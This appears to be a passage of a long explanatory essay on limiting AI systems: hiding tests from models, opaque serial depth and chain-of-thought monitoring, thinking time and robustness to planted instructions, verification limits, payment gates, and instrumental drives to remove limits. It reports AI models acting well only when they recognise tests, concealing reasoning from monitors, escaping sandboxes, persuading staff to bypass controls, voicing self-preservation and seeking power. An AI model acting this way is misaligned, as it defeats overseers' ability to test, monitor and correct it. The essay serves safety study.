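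A reasonable compromise is to let people control what the system remembers. If an agent deletes something by mistake, a programmer can add a warning to its standing instructions, even though the agent can't save anything itself. This takes staff time and works only if someone notices the mistake. If the agent writes its own notes, people should at least be able to read and delete them.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting the working memory of a human-level AI to two or three pointers to items in a slower long-term store, far fewer than the seven or so items people can hold in mind at once. The nearest equivalent in a language model is its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. A model restricted to two or three items could hardly follow a paragraph of text.

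### Hiding the test

Drivers slow down for a speed camera they can see, so its photographs are a poor guide to how they drive elsewhere. Testers have a similar reason for not wanting a model to recognise a test. Let m be the share of real tasks in which a model misbehaves, and r the share of tests that it recognises. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use, testers will measure a rate of

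m × (1 − r).

A model that misbehaves in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. Testers could correct for this if they knew what share of tests the model recognises, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It might also hide its abilities, which is a separate problem.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted designers to prevent an AI from deleting its logs or knowing that it is being observed. They took this worry from Bostrom, who thought an AI might realise that its makers were judging it and behave well until it no longer had to fear them. They also suggested building in the spotlight effect, the human tendency to overestimate how many people are watching. A system that always believes it is being observed has no reason to behave differently in a test, but this protection ends if it learns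 that it is sometimes unobserved.

In 2026, testers can't rely on a capable model not knowing that it is being tested. Some models can tell, and researchers are looking for methods that work even then. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real users' requests. They could also filter articles about AI testing out of the training data, but that would probably help only a little, because a model can notice an implausible company name or a password left in an oddly convenient place without having read about tests.

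Hiding the difference between a test and reality can also be dangerous. Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, for instance, let models that had been given a fictional scenario reach real organisations' machines. A model that would stop if it knew the targets were real is like the well-meaning robot without a camera. More realistic tests make it easier for a model to mistake real people for part of a test, which is another reason to cut tests off from the internet.

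For systems already in use, a company can avoid the deception by checking a random sample of real work. It can tell the system truthfully that someone may review any task, while keeping the selection secret. An honest system doesn't need to know which tasks the reviewers will pick. But the review may come after the damage, so these checks cannot replace testing before release.

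## Limits on how much a model can think

A developer can limit how much a model reasons before giving a single answer. Withholding information doesn't do this, because the model can still reason at length about what it does know, and a cap on power or operations restricts only the total amount of calculation. The developer can instead restrict how much the model works out before it has to write something down, or how much it may write before it answers. The first limit helps oversight because the model has to reason where people can read it, while the second hinders oversight by leaving them less to read.

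### Why long reasoning appears in writing

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers in sequence. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one in the same pass. The model has to output it as a token, which the next pass takes as input along with the rest of the text. This is one reason why models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer a hard question.

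Suppose each of 1,000 lockers contains a slip with the number of another locker. A model has to start at locker 12 and follow the slips 30 times. If following one slip takes one layer and the model has ten layers, it can follow ten slips per token. It therefore has to write down at least two lockers along the way, and anyone can check them. In general, if a task needs N steps in a row and the model can take d steps per token, the number of intermediate results it has to write is at least

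N/d − 1, rounded up.

A model with 30 layers could go straight to the answer and show nothing.

The formula assumes that the steps have to happen in sequence. The ten-layer model could instead work out where two slips lead for all the lockers at once, then four, then eight. Five such rounds cover 32 slips, so it might not need to write anything either. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves a related result. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can't solve some sequential problems over long inputs, but letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length is enough for two important kinds of problem: tracking something that changes according to fixed rules, and finding out whether a route connects two points in a network.

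Planning seems harder to shorten. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that under widely believed conjectures, shallow calculations can't solve some problems of planning a series of actions. This is encouraging because an elaborate scheme against a model's overseers would need planning. But a harmful act that takes little planning may need no written reasoning.

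### Measuring hidden depth

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors at Google DeepMind also made the idea measurable by defining opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that doesn't pass through anything people can read. They count the steps by breaking a network down into operations on at most two numbers each. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add both pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. An artificial neuron with four inputs has a depth of 4, because it takes one step to multiply the inputs by their weights, two to add the products and one to apply the neuron's output rule.

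For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This comes to 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the text adds only 20 steps, so a longer document gives the model hardly any more room for hidden sequential reasoning. These figures are upper bounds, since a cleverer arrangement might do the same calculation in fewer steps.

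Other designs would allow far more. The last column of the table below scales the Gemma figure to a model that reasons for 1,000 tokens or hidden "thoughts", to show roughly how large the change would be.

| Design | How far information can travel unread | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Up through the layers once | 12,000 |
| Looped layers, with the whole network run four times per token | Up through the layers four times | 47,000 |
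| Recurrent layers | Also sideways, from each token to the next | Grows with the length of the text |
| Reasoning in hidden states, which the model feeds back to itself instead of words | Through all 1,000 thoughts | 12 million |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | From one session to the next | No fixed limit |

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can understand the intermediate drafts, and roughly 48 times if they can't.

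Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Text counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or computer code. Developers must not then add outputs that lack a meaning people understand, or alter the model so that it treats the words as a code for something else. Under this rule, an inspector can work out the depth from a model's plans before anyone trains it. A regulator could use such a limit much more easily than one that requires testing a finished model.

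However, the depth doesn't change if later training makes the chain of thought unreadable in practice. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of readability. They find that depth has grown slowly in open models and would probably keep growing slowly with ordinary transformers, but switching to reasoning in hidden states could increase it enormously.

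### The dispute over looped layers

In September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used looped layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

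Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that looping adds hidden calculation just as extra layers do, and that a larger model could have the same effect. A network of 32 layers that runs twice has about the same depth as one of 64 layers that runs once, so a cap on depth would make more sense than a rule against looping.

Loops are easier to increase than layers. Extra layers make training slower and more expensive, and nobody can add them to a finished model by changing a setting. A developer might train a looped model with a few loops and then run it with more, although some looped models perform worse with more loops than they had in training. A depth limit should therefore apply to the model as people run it, and an inspector would have to check the loop count again after release.

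### How much the writing reveals

Even a shallow model can leave things of interest out of its written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes a model's need to write out its reasoning from its propensity to do so, and a limit on depth affects only the need. When an ordinary transformer writes out reasoning that it could do without writing, it does so because of its propensity, which training can change without altering the architecture.

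Models can do many tasks with little written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models had to answer within 32 tokens, too few to write out several steps of reasoning. They still scored between 68 and 95 percent on two sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Someone checking the chain of thought may therefore miss a bad decision if the model can reach it with that little written reasoning.

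*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states could be used to predict the next eight tokens of its chain of thought. It found little evidence of planning ahead, except in tasks with a regular pattern. This suggests that models don't usually finish their reasoning internally before writing it out, although a failed prediction can't prove that the information isn't there. However, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that the last part of the reasoning often had no effect on the answer or made it worse, so a reader may be studying sentences that didn't help produce the answer. In one set of school mathematics problems, the useful part ended at about the fifth step of six.

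OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. At most lengths, Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence the reader needed.

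The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but it didn't close everywhere. On some health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion swayed Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Readers who saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers who saw everything generally did worse.

OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning. If Pachocki's figure is right, this happened without a large increase in depth over GPT-4. Depth measures the number of steps but not what a model achieves in each one, and a better model may solve in one pass what an older one had to work through in writing. A fixed depth limit could therefore become less restrictive as models improve, much as a compute cap does.

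Some of the protection remains. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so lengthy reasoning still seems to be visible. It also reports that Astra respects security boundaries more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a model behaves better while explaining itself less, outsiders have weaker grounds for relying on it. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI accepts that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. In the system card, it adds that it won't accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders could hold the company to this more easily if it published the limit as a number.

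### Would a penalty on computation favour honesty?

A more ambitious hope is that limits on thinking could make a model honest in the first place. A deceptive model has to do its task and also work out whether anyone is checking, what they want to see and how to keep its story consistent. An honest model can skip the extra work. Developers might exploit the difference by training a model to minimise

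E + λC,

where E is its error on the training tasks, C is the amount of computation it uses and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an honest and a deceptive model both make errors on 2 percent of tasks, but the honest one uses 100 units of computation and the deceptive one 105. Without a penalty, they score the same. With any penalty at all, the honest model scores better.

The argument depends on honesty taking less computation than deception. A model that tries to do what its users actually want needs a good understanding of their wishes, which can be complicated. "Do whatever gets a high grade" may be a simpler goal. If the honest model needs 110 units of computation and the deceptive one needs fewer, the penalty favours the deceptive one.

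In 2019, Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* gave a more formal argument against the hope. A minimal circuit is the smallest network of simple operations that performs a task. Hubinger assumes that the minimal circuit for some task works by search, meaning it considers several options and picks the one that best serves an internal goal. He argues that, if so, one can construct a task whose minimal circuit searches with the wrong goal. The circuit behaves well in training because good behaviour there also serves that goal.

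A shop's purchasing system roughly illustrates how this could happen. To do its job, the system already has to predict which orders the manager will approve. Aiming for approval may then take no more circuitry than aiming for the good of the shop. Both goals could lead to the same orders while the manager checks everything carefully, but they lead to different ones when the manager goes on holiday.

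Hubinger's argument shows at most that a small network isn't guaranteed to be honest, not that small networks are usually deceptive. It also depends on search being the most efficient way to do some task. Stored rules of thumb may often be enough, and they can be more efficient.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize the size of the network, because developers fix the number of layers and parameters beforehand and the model can use all of them. A limit on serial depth would do little against a deceptive model that checks for observers while it works on the task, because a parallel check adds computation but no depth. A penalty on computation large enough to eliminate such checks would probably eliminate useful thinking too, and a competitor without the penalty would have the better model. These practical difficulties don't refute the hope that such limits would prevent deception, but that hope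 gives a developer no good reason to trust a model just because it is small or fast.

### Experiments with thinking time

Developers can easily vary how much a model writes before it answers, and several groups have studied how this changes its behaviour.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resisted manipulation better when they thought for longer. In some tests, the models solved arithmetic problems that contained planted instructions to give a wrong answer. In others, they answered questions from web pages that contained planted instructions. In most tests, the attackers' success rate fell towards zero as thinking time increased, although the researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks.

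Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level was in use. On average they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so small differences between levels mean little.

More thinking didn't help when the rules were unclear. For example, a request for general information about privacy may have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and attackers found acceptable-looking versions of forbidden requests at every level of thinking. In a few arithmetic tests, attacks at first became more successful as the model thought more, because it needed some thought to work out what the attacker wanted. Very tight limits on thinking can therefore protect a model from manipulation, but only because the model can't follow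 the instructions.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra thinking also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning. This gives operators a reason to show the chain of thought to their own monitors but not to every user. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra thinking helps most in models that are already fairly robust, so it can't make up for poor training.

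In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for cases in which thinking longer makes answers worse. They gave nine models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant material. A question might mention an apple and an orange, add some statements about probability, then ask how many fruits there are. The correct answer was always two. The table compares some of their results with those of the attacks on o1-preview.

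| Test | Model | Little thinking | Much thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that people needed to break a rule (Zaremba and colleagues) | o1-preview | 11.0 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks first found at another level (Zaremba and colleagues) | o1-preview | 36% | 19% |
| Counting with irrelevant mathematics (Gema and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% correct | 85–90% correct |
| Counting with irrelevant computer code (Gema and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% correct | About 80% correct |
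| Counting with five irrelevant statements (Gema and colleagues) | DeepSeek R1 | 70% correct | 30% correct |

The DeepSeek result is the weakest evidence for a cap, although it looks the most dramatic. Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to think, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. A model may think longer because it is already confused. When the researchers asked DeepSeek R1 for different amounts of thinking, they didn't see the same fall in accuracy. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini improved when they asked it to think more, although its longest answers were less accurate when it chose how long to think. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of thinking.

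The researchers had designed these questions to cause mistakes, and accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. They also asked models about their own attitudes, and Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. That result is worth watching, but answering a question about being switched off is different from resisting a shutdown.

When a model does go wrong, it matters whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next. It calls the share due to variance error-incoherence:

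error-incoherence = variance ÷ total error.

Suppose the correct price of a delivery is $100. If a model always outputs $110, its error is all bias. If it outputs $90 half the time and $110 the other half, its average squared error is the same but is all variance. If it outputs $100 and $120 equally often, bias and variance contribute equally, so the incoherence, which is the share of error due to variance, is 50 percent. Failures due to bias look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while those due to variance look more like industrial accidents. The paper finds that the effect of greater capability on incoherence depends on how difficult the task is.

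Whether a cap on thinking would help depends on the kind of error that long reasoning causes. If long reasoning makes a model's answers scatter, an operator can sample several and take the average or the most common one, without capping anything. Averaging won't help if long reasoning pushes every answer in the same wrong direction, but a cap might. An operator can't choose between these remedies from an experiment that reports only accuracy.

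### Choosing what to cap

Together, these results are evidence against using a low, uniform cap on written thinking as a safety measure. A cap would probably make models easier to manipulate, and it would remove reasoning that people use to check them. In OpenAI's tests, longer chains of thought were generally more informative, for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The main benefit of a cap would be fewer mistakes on simple tasks with distracting details, where long thinking also wastes money.

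Capping hidden depth, the number of sequential steps a model can compute without writing anything down, has more advantages if the model can still write at length. The model must still write out long reasoning, and an inspector can check the cap from the model's design. But a short harmful thought could still stay hidden, and the model might not write clearly.

The robustness results may apply less in 2026, because they come from old models and developers now train directly against manipulation. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of planted instructions in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra tends to write shorter reasoning. Long thinking is therefore not the only way to make a model robust. The robustness experiments also gave more thinking time to models that were mostly trying to follow their rules, so they don't show how a cap on thinking would affect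 a model with a harmful goal.

An operator can follow the advice of Gema and colleagues and test the model on a particular job at several reasoning lengths. An agent that sorts invoices might do best with 500 tokens of reasoning, while one that decides whether a suspicious email is genuine might need 5,000. The operator then has to keep paying for the longer reasoning. Every written token takes time and electricity, so a developer who can do the same thinking in hidden states will be tempted to, even if nobody wants to make the model harder to read.

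## Whether limited systems are easier to prove safe

Testing an agent that sorts invoices shows only how it handles the test invoices, whereas a proof would cover every invoice it could receive. Some computer scientists argue that nobody can prove AI systems safe in general, while others think suitable limits make proof possible. Both views are compatible with the mathematics, because the impossibility results rule out a method that works for every program, and a developer usually needs to prove only one program safe.

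### Why no checker works for every program

Some programs finish, while others run forever, perhaps because they are searching for a number that doesn't exist. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no checker can tell in every case whether a program will stop. If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program loops forever, and if the checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

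Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the halting problem to almost everything that programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no general procedure can decide which ones have it. For example, no procedure can decide for all programs whether they will ever output a customer's password. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines, which is easy to count.

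Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. For any program T, one can build a second program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm if and only if T halts, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, if containing it means blocking it whenever it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. Using an AI system as the checker doesn't remove the difficulty. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that a well-behaved system that is accurate and trusted at this kind of checking can't also be a human-level reasoner, as the paper defines the term.

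These results don't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that only prints "hello" clearly stops. A cautious checker can approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest, but it will always reject some harmless programs too, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states. Programmers already accept this tradeoff when they use type systems. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains that type systems restrict how people may write a program so that certain properties become decidable. A typical type system rejects a line that adds a number to a name, even if the program would never reach that line.

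A permission barrier doesn't have to predict whether a program will cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence's programming language contains an explicit operation that harms people. If harm did come as one recognisable operation, the barrier could refuse every attempt to use it. Real harm seldom takes that form, and this is a more serious obstacle for builders of barriers than undecidability.

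Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have verified restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. They think this approach can't help with a superintelligence, because work on epidemics, poverty or climate change requires an unrestricted program that takes in the state of the whole world. That is a judgement about usefulness, not part of their theorem. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of molecules, but it already helps biologists.

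### Machines that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that developers should build only systems that are certain to stop. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations and outputs its answer. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so a tester could in principle run them all and have another program, the "judge", mark each output as acceptable or not.

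Melo and colleagues stress that this makes safety decidable but doesn't guarantee it. The check may show that the system is unsafe. Somebody also has to write the judge, and a judge that accepts harmful outputs will pass a harmful system.

They later published the argument under a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). However, the method needs a limit on the size of the input as well as on running time. Without an input limit, a program could receive any number n, run another program T for n steps and delete a company's files if T has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but it deletes the files for some n if and only if T eventually stops. A procedure that could determine whether such programs are safe for every n would therefore solve the halting problem. Melo and colleagues do assume a fixed input length in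 their example.

A single answer from a language model takes a limited number of steps, but an agent feeds the results of its actions back to the model and may repeat this loop forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of rounds. They also suggest limiting the possible final states to about 32, so that specialists could examine each one.

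### The objection from Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finite machines don't escape undecidability. The objection rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is true of all finite structures. First-order logic is a standard formal language for describing objects and the relations between them.

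The proof again uses the halting problem. A logical statement can describe a complete run of program T as a grid, with one row for each moment and one column for each memory cell. A finite grid that fits the description exists if and only if T stops. A procedure that could settle questions about all finite grids would therefore also determine whether T stops.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an exhaustive search can settle whether any one fixed structure is safe. But he objects that an AGI that rewrites its own code could turn into many different finite machines, and a safety certificate would have to cover all of them.

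A builder who needs to certify only one machine can ignore this objection until the machine changes, just as a lift inspector doesn't have to approve every lift that could be built. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system's next change to itself will preserve its safety, and warns that a new version may act before anyone has certified it. But if the new version is also a fixed finite machine, the builder can check it in the same way and keep the old version in service until the check is complete. This requires a further limit on the system, which must be unable to install its own changes.

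### What a complete check would cost

Even for one fixed machine, a complete check can take far too long. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Each additional token multiplies that number by 50,000.

| Input | Possibilities | Time at a million checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten on/off switches | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
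| Three sensors with 256 levels each | 17 million | 17 seconds |
| Five tokens of text | 3 × 10²³ | 10 billion years |
| 1,000 tokens of text | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 10⁴⁶⁸⁵ years |

Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ possibilities as a manageable number, which is enough to cover every sequence of five tokens, or about four words. Even that is optimistic, because a million machines each running a billion checks a second would need 38 years. A counter that stops an agent after 100 rounds doesn't make its behaviour exhaustively checkable either, because if the agent reads 1,000 new tokens in each round, it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁸⁹⁷ possible histories.

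A proof can cover infinitely many inputs with one short calculation. For example, if an artificial neuron outputs 2x − 3y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1, its output must lie between −3 and 2. Verification programs can carry such ranges through a network layer by layer, but the ranges tend to widen until they are too loose to rule out a bad output. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions gives tighter ranges, though the number of regions can grow enormously.

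*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input can make a transformer produce a given result, such as approving a payment to a stranger. It covers encoders, which are transformers that process a text without writing a continuation. The question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable if the network stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real chips do, so this limit makes a proof possible in principle. The proof can still be impractical, because for some versions of the problem the time needed for an exact answer must, in the worst case, grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

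### When a system checks its own rules

Developers might hope that a system could at least check its own understanding of its rules. Young (2025), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, illustrates the difficulty with a system that must be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. Each term has two possible meanings:

- "Helpful" means doing what users request or serving their best interests.
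- "Honest" means not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
- "Privacy" means not sharing data or not recording conversations.

Some meanings conflict. In the example, following users' requests requires a record of the conversation, and correcting misconceptions is compatible only with serving users' best interests, so only five of the eight combinations are consistent. Each additional term doubles the number of combinations, so 30 terms give more than a billion. Young proves that deciding whether a consistent combination exists is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed combination, but no known method quickly finds a consistent one in every case.

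Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules can't have checked them completely. This inference is too strong, because NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. A computer can try eight combinations in an instant, and existing programs often solve much larger problems of this type. Young replies that safety depends on the hardest cases, since attackers look for them. But an attacker usually chooses only the prompt, while the developer writes the rules and can keep them simple.

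Young recommends simpler rules, in which each conclusion leads directly to the next. For example, if a file contains customer data, it is confidential, and if it is confidential, the agent may not send it. Checking such a chain requires no search. In the shorter paper on physical limits, Young asks whether restricting a system's possible states or actions would also make self-checking manageable, and leaves the question open.

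A successful check would show only that the rules are consistent. If five consistent readings remain, the system might still choose one its developers didn't intend. Young suggests it should stop and ask a person when the remaining readings differ on something critical to safety.

### Are the strongest impossibility claims justified?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further and claims to prove in five ways that nobody can guarantee highly capable AI is safe. Yao sees three options: constrain capability until verification is feasible, accept a risk that nobody can eliminate, or find a new approach to safety. Constraining capability is reasonable advice, but the strongest claims behind it don't hold up.

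Yao claims that verification is intractable even if people tolerate a small error rate. He starts with a logical formula with m variables and constructs a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. Proving the system perfectly safe requires proving the formula true for all 2ᵐ inputs, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. The argument works only if the tolerated error rate is below 2⁻ᵐ, so that a single unsafe input exceeds it.

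Yao says that a tolerance of one error in a billion falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. By the paper's own condition, this is true only if m, the number of input bits, is 29 or less. A computer can try all 537 million inputs of a 29-bit system. The proof doesn't cover that tolerance for the larger systems Yao worries about.

Another claim is that safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume among the possible settings, so training will almost never find one. Yao argues that a small change can always make a safe network unsafe. That isn't true of a network with a safety margin. Consider a controller that multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a single parameter w, and is safe if the result never exceeds 10. With w at 8, any small change leaves it safe. In Yao's experiment with 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372 percent) met the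 safety threshold. Safe policies were rare in this random sample, but that doesn't show that they have zero volume, and training doesn't pick policies at random.

Yao also calculates that the share of safe systems shrinks very quickly as the number of inputs grows. The calculation assumes that exactly one pattern of behaviour is safe, but an assistant can usually answer a question harmlessly in many ways.

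The case for constraining capability holds even if all of these claims are false. A system with fewer inputs and simpler behaviour takes less work to check completely, as the table of inputs shows. Developers also don't have to verify the most capable part of a system if they can verify a smaller component that controls what that part does.

### Where limits make proof practical

Small controllers with a fixed set of actions are the clearest case of limits making safety easier to prove. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks had 300 neurons in its hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters. A network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and picks one of five answers: "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to either side. For most of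 the networks, the researchers proved that the answer is never "clear of conflict" in a defined range of situations where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

The fixed set of answers made it easy to state what must never happen. A model that writes free text has no fixed set of answers. An 8-billion-parameter model is also about 600,000 times as large as one of these networks.

A developer can avoid having to verify a larger model by putting a verified program between it and the world. In Melo and colleagues' version, this program, the judge, checks every output at runtime and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system's outputs therefore always pass the judge's check, whatever the model produces. If the model might never answer, a timer can supply the default.

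Suppose a company lets a model propose payments to its suppliers. A small program approves at most ten payments a day, each of $500 or less, and only to accounts on an approved list. If the developers prove that the program enforces these rules and that the model has no other way to pay, the company can't lose more than $5,000 a day through the model's payments. This limit holds even if nobody understands how the model works. The program has to keep count of the day's payments, because it couldn't enforce the daily limit by checking each payment separately.

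A gate that checks an agent's tool calls can't enforce every kind of rule. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites a result by Ray that, roughly, the gate must be able to tell from the actions so far whether the rule still holds. It can enforce a limit of ten payments by blocking the eleventh, but it can't make the model pay a supplier on time. It also can't tell whether an invoice is genuine if the request doesn't contain the evidence. Blocking an action also requires a safe default. Delaying a payment by a day is usually harmless, but an autopilot can't safely do nothing when a command is rejected.

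The gate runs on other software, which may have flaws. Developers can prove some of that software correct too, but this takes a lot of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart and could therefore form part of a sandbox. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, compared with tens of millions of lines in Linux. The proof that seL4's code follows its specification ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years.

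A proof covers only the model of the world on which it is based. The original seL4 proof depended on the hardware working correctly and the compiler translating the code faithfully, among other assumptions. A proof that a robot always stops in time may assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, in which case it does not cover someone who runs. If OpenAI had proved its network barrier correct on the assumption that the package store was secure, the proof could have remained valid while the agents left through the store.

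A proof about the payment gate also doesn't cover ways around it. The model might persuade an employee to send the money by hand, and the company would have to test the model with the people who use it to find out how likely that is.

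## Whether a system will try to remove its limits

Whether a model would try to talk an employee into bypassing the payment gate depends partly on what it would gain. Some researchers argue that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to get around its limits, because it could achieve more without them. If they are right, a limit has to withstand deliberate attempts to remove it as well as accidents, and developers may do better to change the system's goals.

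### Why a limit can be worth removing

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources even if their goals were harmless. He called these tendencies drives and expected them in systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) restated the idea in terms of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for many goals, so systems with very different goals may all seek them. Bostrom finds "drive" misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. For example, most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

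A rough calculation shows when this reasoning applies to a limit. Let V₀ be what the system can achieve if it respects the limit and V₁ what it could achieve without it. An attempt to remove the limit succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the operator shuts the system down and it achieves nothing. A system that cares only about its expected achievement will make the attempt when

p × V₁ > V₀.

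Suppose an agent aims to write as many reports as possible by Friday. It can write 100 under its cap on computing power and 1,000 without the cap. If a failed attempt to remove the cap would leave it with no reports, it should try only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. The operator can lower that chance by building a stronger barrier, but can also change the goal so that 1,000 reports are worth no more than 100.

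Bostrom names some exceptions. An agent may not try to gather resources if it lacks the technology to get them easily, or if rivals already hold them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turn the argument into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide a simplified world into regions, where the agent's actions use up or produce resources that it can use elsewhere. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but could build solar panels there that eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. If it builds them using only resources it would otherwise leave idle, it is never worse off by its own standards, and it is better off if the extra energy allows a better action in another region. The agent's indifference to the region therefore doesn't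 protect the people who live there.

In the same model, the agent trades with others only when trade gains it more than taking their resources would. The model assumes the agent always finds its best strategy. It also matters whether the plan gains more resources than it uses, which the panels may not do if the region's owners fight back.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It applies to an agent whose actions move it among a finite set of states, each with a reward.

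Suppose an agent can go left, where it is switched off permanently, or right, where it can choose any of three other states and stay there. It cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states, and "off" gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. Going right is therefore optimal in the other 18, or 75 percent, whatever the four rewards are. If the right-hand path led to 1,000 end states, the share would be 99.9 percent.

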